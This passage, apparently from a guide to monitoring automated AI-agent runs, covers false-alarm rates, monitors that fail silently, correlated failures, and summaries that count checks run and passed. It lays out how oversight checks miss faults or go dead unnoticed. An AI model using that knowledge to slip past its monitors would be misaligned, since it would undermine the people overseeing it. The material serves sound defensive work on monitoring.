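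False alarms may be the greater problem. If the shop ran seven checks every night and each gave a false alarm on 2% of nights, it would get about 51 false alarms a year. With three real faults a year, only one alarm in 18 would be real. People soon learn to ignore such alarms or filter them out, and Wu's quiet-hours filter suppressed a real emergency.

Some checks are likely to raise more false alarms than others. A size comparison is almost never wrong about whether the harness cut a file, so it can justify stopping the run. A second model's warning that a report looks thin is much less reliable, so it may be better to put it in a weekly list than to send it as a text message at night.

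### When the monitor fails silently

Adding monitors may only move the problem, because a monitor is also a program that can stop or wrongly report success, and a monitor for the monitor has the same weakness. In Wu's case, the monitoring program that was down for seven days had stopped because a standard text tool failed on invalid characters. Wu also found that the old version of bash on macOS could silently disable a monitor's alarm about its own errors. The model that reviews the assistant's messages had faults too.

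A monitor can also fail silently, but it can be much simpler than the system it watches. An agent depends on a model, several providers, dozens of tools and a long history, while a program that checks whether a file is less than a day old needs only a few lines of code. Such a program can fail in fewer ways, and those ways are easier to test. Two of these programs on different machines can also check each other, which avoids an endless chain of monitors.

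Adding monitors helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If two independent checks each miss 10% of faults, both will miss the same fault about 1% of the time. But if all alarms go through a mail server that is down 2% of the time, at least 2% of alarms will be missed no matter how many checks are added. The second machine and the text message in the shop's heartbeat therefore help more than another check on the first machine would.

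Summaries can also make it easier to notice checks that have stopped running if they state how many checks ran out of the total. Wu's audits left crashed checks out of the summary, whereas "812 of 827 checks ran, 812 passed" would show that 15 are missing. This count would not have exposed Wu's empty checks, which counted as having run and passed, so a team also has to repeat its sabotage tests. A check that works when it is written can stop working after an update. If the team runs sabotage tests on every check once a month, a broken one can go unnoticed for about a month at most, provided that somebody notices when the expected alarm doesn't come.
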